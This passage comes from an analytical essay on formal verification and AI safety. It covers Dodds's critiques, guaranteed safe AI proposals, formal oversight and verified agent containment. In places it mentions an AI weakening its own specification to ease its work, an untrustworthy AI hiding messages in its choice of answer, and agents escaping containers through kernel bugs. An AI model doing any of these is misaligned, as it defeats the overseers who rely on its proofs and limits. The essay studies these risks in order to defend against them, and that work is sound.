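Neither bug contradicts a theorem, because the proofs are about lean-zip's definitions as interpreted in Lean's logic and assume the runtime is correct. The result is good evidence that verification works where people apply it, as the post says. But a slide from Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, later said the AI had "proved the code correct", which obscures the fact that the archive reader had no theorems. The theorem on the slide is also weaker than it looks, since it would hold for a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged. The lean-zip project had other proofs and tests to rule this out.

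A later bug did let people prove something false, but only through native_decide, a Lean feature that experts already treat with caution. It works by running compiled code and accepting the result as proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. For the same request, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the whole text. Anything can be proved from a contradiction like this, so the company "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel, Lean's proof checker, was not at fault. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions would have shown that it also relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

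Bugs like these are much less worrying than a missing specification, because once someone finds one, everybody agrees that it is a bug.

### Who checks an AI's specification?

An AI might also write the specifications, since they are so hard to write, but Dodds objected in the lecture, according to the digest, that it would then be grading its own homework. It could make its job easier by leaving out a clause, as in the one-clause specification of sorting, and a person would have to notice. For a large system, even a reviewer who trusts the proof has a lot to read, as seL4's specification is more than half as long as its code.

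A member of the audience pointed out that people who hand their proofs to an AI lose one way of finding mistakes in their specifications. When they write proofs by hand, they may notice that a theorem is suspiciously easy to prove, which can mean it is too weak, or impossible to prove, which can mean it does not match the code. In Dodds's Lean experiment, a failed proof exposed a badly chosen data type.

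An AI could pass some of them on by reporting which theorems were trivial, or by looking for absurd programs that also meet the specification, such as a sorting function that always returns an empty list. But somebody would still have to judge whether a strange program that meets the specification is a mistake or something nobody minds. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, likewise leaves people to check that the formal statement is the one they meant.

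The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is less worried. He expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, and agrees that the challenge will then move to the specification. But he counts this as progress, because writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand". AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. Subtleties may get lost, but he thinks the risk is manageable.

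seL4 supports his comparison, since its proof is far longer than its specification. But seL4 is one of the systems that Dodds considers naturally easy to specify. And once an AI writes the proofs, it no longer matters much how long they would have taken by hand. The owner of a system has to decide whether a specification is worth writing at all. Kleppmann offers no evidence that translation errors are manageable. That is easiest to believe when the formal statement is short, and even then Heiser did not trust himself to write the last clause for sorting.

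### Specifying only part of a system

A developer can prove something useful about a web browser without fully defining what a browser should do. The Rust compiler guarantees that ordinary Rust programs have no memory errors, whatever else they do, and Dodds uses this as an example of a simple specification. The same property applies to a browser, a PDF reader or a compression library. It rules out a large class of attacks, although a memory-safe browser could still send a password to the wrong website.

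Pavel Panchekha, who works on formally specifying web page layout, argues that most programs have many specifications at different levels. A University of Washington project called Neutrons set out to verify the software of a machine that treats cancer with neutron beams. Nobody knows enough to prove that the machine cures cancer, but it is possible to prove that the beam turns on and off when it should, and the designers' plan for treating patients depends on that. Similarly, no one can formalize "attractive" for a web page, but a designer who has chosen three columns of links for the footer can check that they appear.

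Sometimes a missing detail doesn't matter. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* gives the example of a customer who hasn't said whether a program should convert units with 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. If the customer is happy with whichever one Claude picks, the request was precise enough.

Tests are partial specifications too, as Dodds says. Each covers only one input or scenario, but tests are useful early, and he wants specifications that are useful just as early and don't force a team to settle everything in advance. The work on the 123 libraries partly achieved this by reusing existing test programs, but the theorems' coverage was as narrow as the tests'.

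### Impossible, or not worth the effort?

These replies do not refute Dodds's strongest claim, because it concerns complete specifications. The PDF case supports part of that claim. Existing PDF readers interpret some files differently, so no specification can give a single correct result for every file and also match all the readers. A specification that allowed every reader's interpretation would match them all, but it would rule out very little.

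Nothing in mathematics prevents the PDF Association from specifying what PDF readers *should* do. It settled the 1993 gap after Galois pointed it out, and it could settle others, but this would take a very long time. Galois reports that the current standard runs to 1,000 pages after 13 years of review, and nobody can guarantee that it is free of ambiguity. Companies would also have to accept each decision, even when it meant their reader could no longer open some customers' files.

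So the essay better supports the claim that writing a complete specification means making thousands of decisions that most owners have no reason to pay for. It doesn't really show that writing one is impossible. Dodds nearly makes the point about cost himself in a footnote, where he doubts that starting every project with a rigorous specification would pass a cost-benefit test. He also hopes that better tools could make specifying accessible to far more people, as they did for programming.

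AI may reduce some of this work. Galois already has a tool that runs many PDF readers on a large collection of files and picks out those the readers handle differently, and an AI could presumably investigate each difference. But it can't make the companies that develop the readers agree on which reader is right.

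## Dodds on proposals to guarantee the safety of AI

Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems are safe, although such systems are much harder to specify than a PDF reader. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that humanity can thrive alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most mental work) if people build it to provably meet requirements they specify. They call this the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI. They expect it to become feasible soon because AI can help with verification and with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs.

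"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 position paper by David "davidad" Dalrymple and others, describes a wider family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI (GSAI). A powerful AI system does not act on the world directly in these designs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by one of the paper's authors, explains that its outputs first go through three components:

- The world model predicts what would happen as a result of an output.
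- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification, sometimes only up to a stated probability.

Suppose an AI that runs a power grid proposes switching off a line for repairs. The world model predicts the load on the other lines, and the specification sets a maximum for each. The verifier blocks the proposal unless it can show that no line will exceed its maximum. Developers who only test the AI may find some bad proposals, but they can't try every state of the grid.

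As in Dodds's account of proof search, nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proofs. In his short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) says 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof. Dodds does not dispute this part of the proposal, but he has doubts about the specification and the world model.

### From ciphers to chatbots

The ranking in Dodds's December 2024 talk, from easiest to hardest to specify, continues past web browsers to AI systems:

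1. cryptographic algorithms
2. operating systems
3. document formats
4. physical systems under computer control, such as nuclear reactors
5. web browsers
6. AI tools for chemical synthesis
7. general conversational AI

Systems further down the list are more complex, more ambiguous and harder to reason about. Users disagree more about what these systems should do, and the systems operate in a more "open world", where nobody can list every situation in advance. GSAI's supporters often have these later kinds in mind, but Dodds had found his industrial examples among the first two.

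He compared an example from near each end. The first is the operating system that must keep high-security data from low-security programs. The verifier proves that every operation respects the security tags. If the system starts safe and no single operation can make it unsafe, no sequence of operations can either. The verifier still has to decide what users' programs might do, but people designed the security levels and the operations, so they can specify both exactly.

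The other example is an AI chemistry tool that must not generate chemicals that harm humans. The plan sounds similar: write a model of harmful chemicals, then prove that a guard program rejects all of them. If the model is a list of 10,000 banned molecules, it is easy to prove that the guard rejects everything on the list, but the proof doesn't cover harmful molecules that nobody listed.

Dodds says a proper model would have to represent chemistry and human biology in fine detail, with probabilities, since the same dose may cure one patient and injure another. It would also have to define "harm", which depends on social convention and law as well as biology. Doctors prescribe chemotherapy drugs, for example, even though they are poisonous. The model would also need a theory of how people could combine chemicals. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them releases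 toxic gas, so a guard that checks one chemical at a time would allow both.

### Doubts about probabilities

Dodds considered whether probabilistic programming could help. In this approach, a modeller writes a program that includes random choices, and a computer works out how likely each outcome is. Dodds answered "maybe", because he thought the technology was at a very early stage. He didn't know how to reason about probabilities at scale, or how to check that a model matches the real world and keeps matching it.

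He also asked whether probabilistic reasoning is valid at all when someone is trying to defeat the system. Suppose a guard wrongly approves one in a million possible requests. If users choose requests at random, the guard fails one time in a million. But an attacker who finds one of those requests can send it every time, and the guard will always fail.

Dodds thought it plausible that AI could help people write specifications, or do the science needed for accurate world models. But he saw a "big divide" between the plausible uses of GSAI and "science fiction". The field had more than fifty years of tools for systems that are easy to specify and roughly none for the others. He called for urgent experiments and more people to work on the problem, and said it was unclear what progress anyone was making. He was judging how ready the tools are, and did not say that GSAI is impossible.

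### How proponents answer

*In response to critiques* answers objections from Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds (a different researcher from Mike Dodds), many of which Mike Dodds also raises. On the world model, Dickson gives the example of the Mars lander Perseverance, whose engineers had guarantees that the onboard software would run correctly but none that the landing would succeed.

The reply accepts that a world model never matches the world exactly, but argues that it can be vague as long as it is not wrong. Let R be everything that can really happen, M everything the model allows, and S everything acceptable. The model is sound if it allows everything that can really happen (R ⊆ M). A proof that M ⊆ S then guarantees that R ⊆ S. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is precise enough if the equipment is safe up to 60.

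But the proof covers only M ⊆ S. R ⊆ M is a claim about the world, and someone has to support it with measurements and science. Spectre showed that the claim was false for models that left out timing.

A cautious model of this kind does help with Dodds's question about attackers, because the modeller doesn't have to guess how likely each request is. Instead, the verifier must show that P(harm | a) ≤ p for every request a that an attacker could choose. The guard with one bad request in a million would fail this test. But the calculation may be even harder at scale, because it has to cover the worst case.

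To catch errors in the model, proponents would monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup if observations stop matching the model's predictions. In one design, a simple, cautious controller stands by while the advanced AI is in charge. At each step, the verifier checks whether the simple controller could still return the system to safety after the next couple of steps. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately. The AI therefore needs proofs that cover only short periods. This design suits a power grid that has a safe state to return to, but a backup controller can't recall a poison that someone has already released.

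The reply says that a GSAI specification doesn't need to define safety completely. It can rule out particular states in a particular setting, and AI tools can look for gaps by generating surprising examples that the specification allows. In one proposal for engineered viruses, a verifier would compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This avoids having to define harm, but it would also block some helpful gene therapies, a loss that proponents accept for the sake of caution.

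The virus test avoids Dodds's problem of defining harm because it addresses a much narrower question. It still needs a sound model of how proteins interact, and it wouldn't help with his chemistry tool, since most poisons are not viruses. The author concedes that the wider defence built on this test is too hard for current capabilities, and also thinks GSAI is a poor fit for chatbots because language is too open-ended, preferring uses such as electrical grids and supply chains. So the two sides agree about the hardest system on Dodds's list and disagree mainly about the systems in the middle.

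### Formal oversight

By April 2026, Dodds was describing his own way to use proofs on AI. He wrote in the abstract of his lecture that AI systems may be the most important software that needs verifying, because they are becoming more capable and more opaque while people give them more power over important decisions. He called his approach formal oversight, according to *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap*, the digest of the lecture.

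Suppose someone asks an AI for a secure VPN, which encrypts traffic between computers. The user can't tell whether the result is secure just by looking at it. Under formal oversight, a person writes a specification in Lean, and the AI then produces the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The user relies on the program only if Lean accepts the proof. Established techniques can already express properties such as memory safety, correct encryption and process isolation, which stops one program from interfering with another.

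Dodds argues that formal oversight scales with AI's abilities. As AI systems become more powerful, their work becomes harder for people to review, but they also get better at proving that it is correct. This argument is good for proofs but weaker for specifications, which people still have to understand and which the digest describes as the problem that more capable AI is least likely to solve. Formal oversight should therefore scale best where the specification can stay the same as the AI improves, as with a rule that an agent may write only to one folder.

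An untrustworthy AI might also hide a message in its choice between several correct answers. The defence of GSAI suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique, so that the AI could only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. That would work for a sorted list of numbers, but not for a sorting program, since many programs sort correctly. For such cases, the author suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

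### Verifying everything beneath an agent

The long-term aim in Dodds's lecture is to contain an AI agent with software and hardware verified at every layer. From top to bottom, the layers are the agent's permissions, the Docker container that separates the agent from the rest of the machine, the OCI layer (an open standard for containers), the operating system's system calls, the Linux kernel and the hardware.

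Each layer depends on the one below. A proof that an agent can't leave its container assumes that the kernel works, so it is of little use if a kernel bug lets the agent out. Proving the kernel correct removes that assumption but introduces others about the hardware.

Much of what this needs doesn't exist yet, including specifications for every layer and tools that can handle real system code. In 2024 Dodds listed adding proofs to an operating system the size of Linux among the things that were possible in a sense but far too expensive. Cheaper proofs would reduce that expense. Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries are a step in this direction, but they cover much narrower properties than a container needs.

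### The software around a model and the model itself

A perfect container would control which files and networks an agent can use, but the agent could still give harmful advice to a user who is allowed to talk to it.

The same distinction applies to the software that runs a language model. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL to build such software with machine-checked proofs. The software has an unusually clean specification for a large system. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, computes the next token (a word or part of one) as a mathematical function of the preceding tokens and its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

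A proof could show that the software computes this function correctly and never lets one user's text affect another's answer, but not that the answer is safe. If the weights produce instructions for making a poison, the verified software will output those instructions. It is therefore fairly easy to specify the chatbot's calculation, but extremely hard to specify how it should behave when people talk to it.

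Proving things about a model's weights looks much less promising. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls this whole line of work a "nonstarter". It cites a method that, even for a toy problem in toy transformers, requires computation that grows almost with the cube of the model's width (the length of the lists of numbers it works on internally). Doubling the width would make the proof take almost eight times as much computation.

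Tegmark's answer is to avoid deploying the most powerful networks at all. Instead, people would use the networks to discover algorithms and then to turn what the networks have learned into ordinary code with proofs. Tegmark says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than steer the rocket himself. In a comment on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro similarly argues that people should design systems whose safety they *can* verify.

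This would avoid the difficulty of proving things about weights, but it depends on how much of a network's knowledge people can extract as code. Tegmark conjectures that the fraction grows with intelligence, noting that cats can't code and people can write down some of what they know. This is weak evidence about superintelligence. The plan also works only for tasks that someone can specify, which may include flying a rocket but not holding a good conversation.

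Tegmark does have results for what he calls "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and its proof. In 2025 the success rates were 82 percent in Dafny (a language with a built-in automatic verifier), 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. On the easier task of proving code that a person had written, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. These results support Dodds's forecast that proofs would become easy to produce. They don't bear on his objection about specifications, because people supplied those.

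### What funders and security experts favour

Much of the practical work is on systems that Dodds would consider relatively easy to specify. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* of ARIA, the British research agency that funds Keystone, still includes long-term bets on theory. But ARIA also pays teams to apply current AI to real problems, and the call that funded Keystone asks for production-ready, security-critical components. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes verified protocols between separate parts of a data centre to protect AI models from the most advanced state attackers. These protocols would make a model harder to steal, but would not make its answers safer.

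Security experts see some value in this narrower kind of proof. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. By this they meant mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI sending data out without permission. Permission rules for AI agents, the top layer of Dodds's stack, ranked third.

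Formal verification was not among the six priorities they considered most cost-effective, which fits Dodds's experience of selling it. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing AI agents and could benefit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for this kind of bias.
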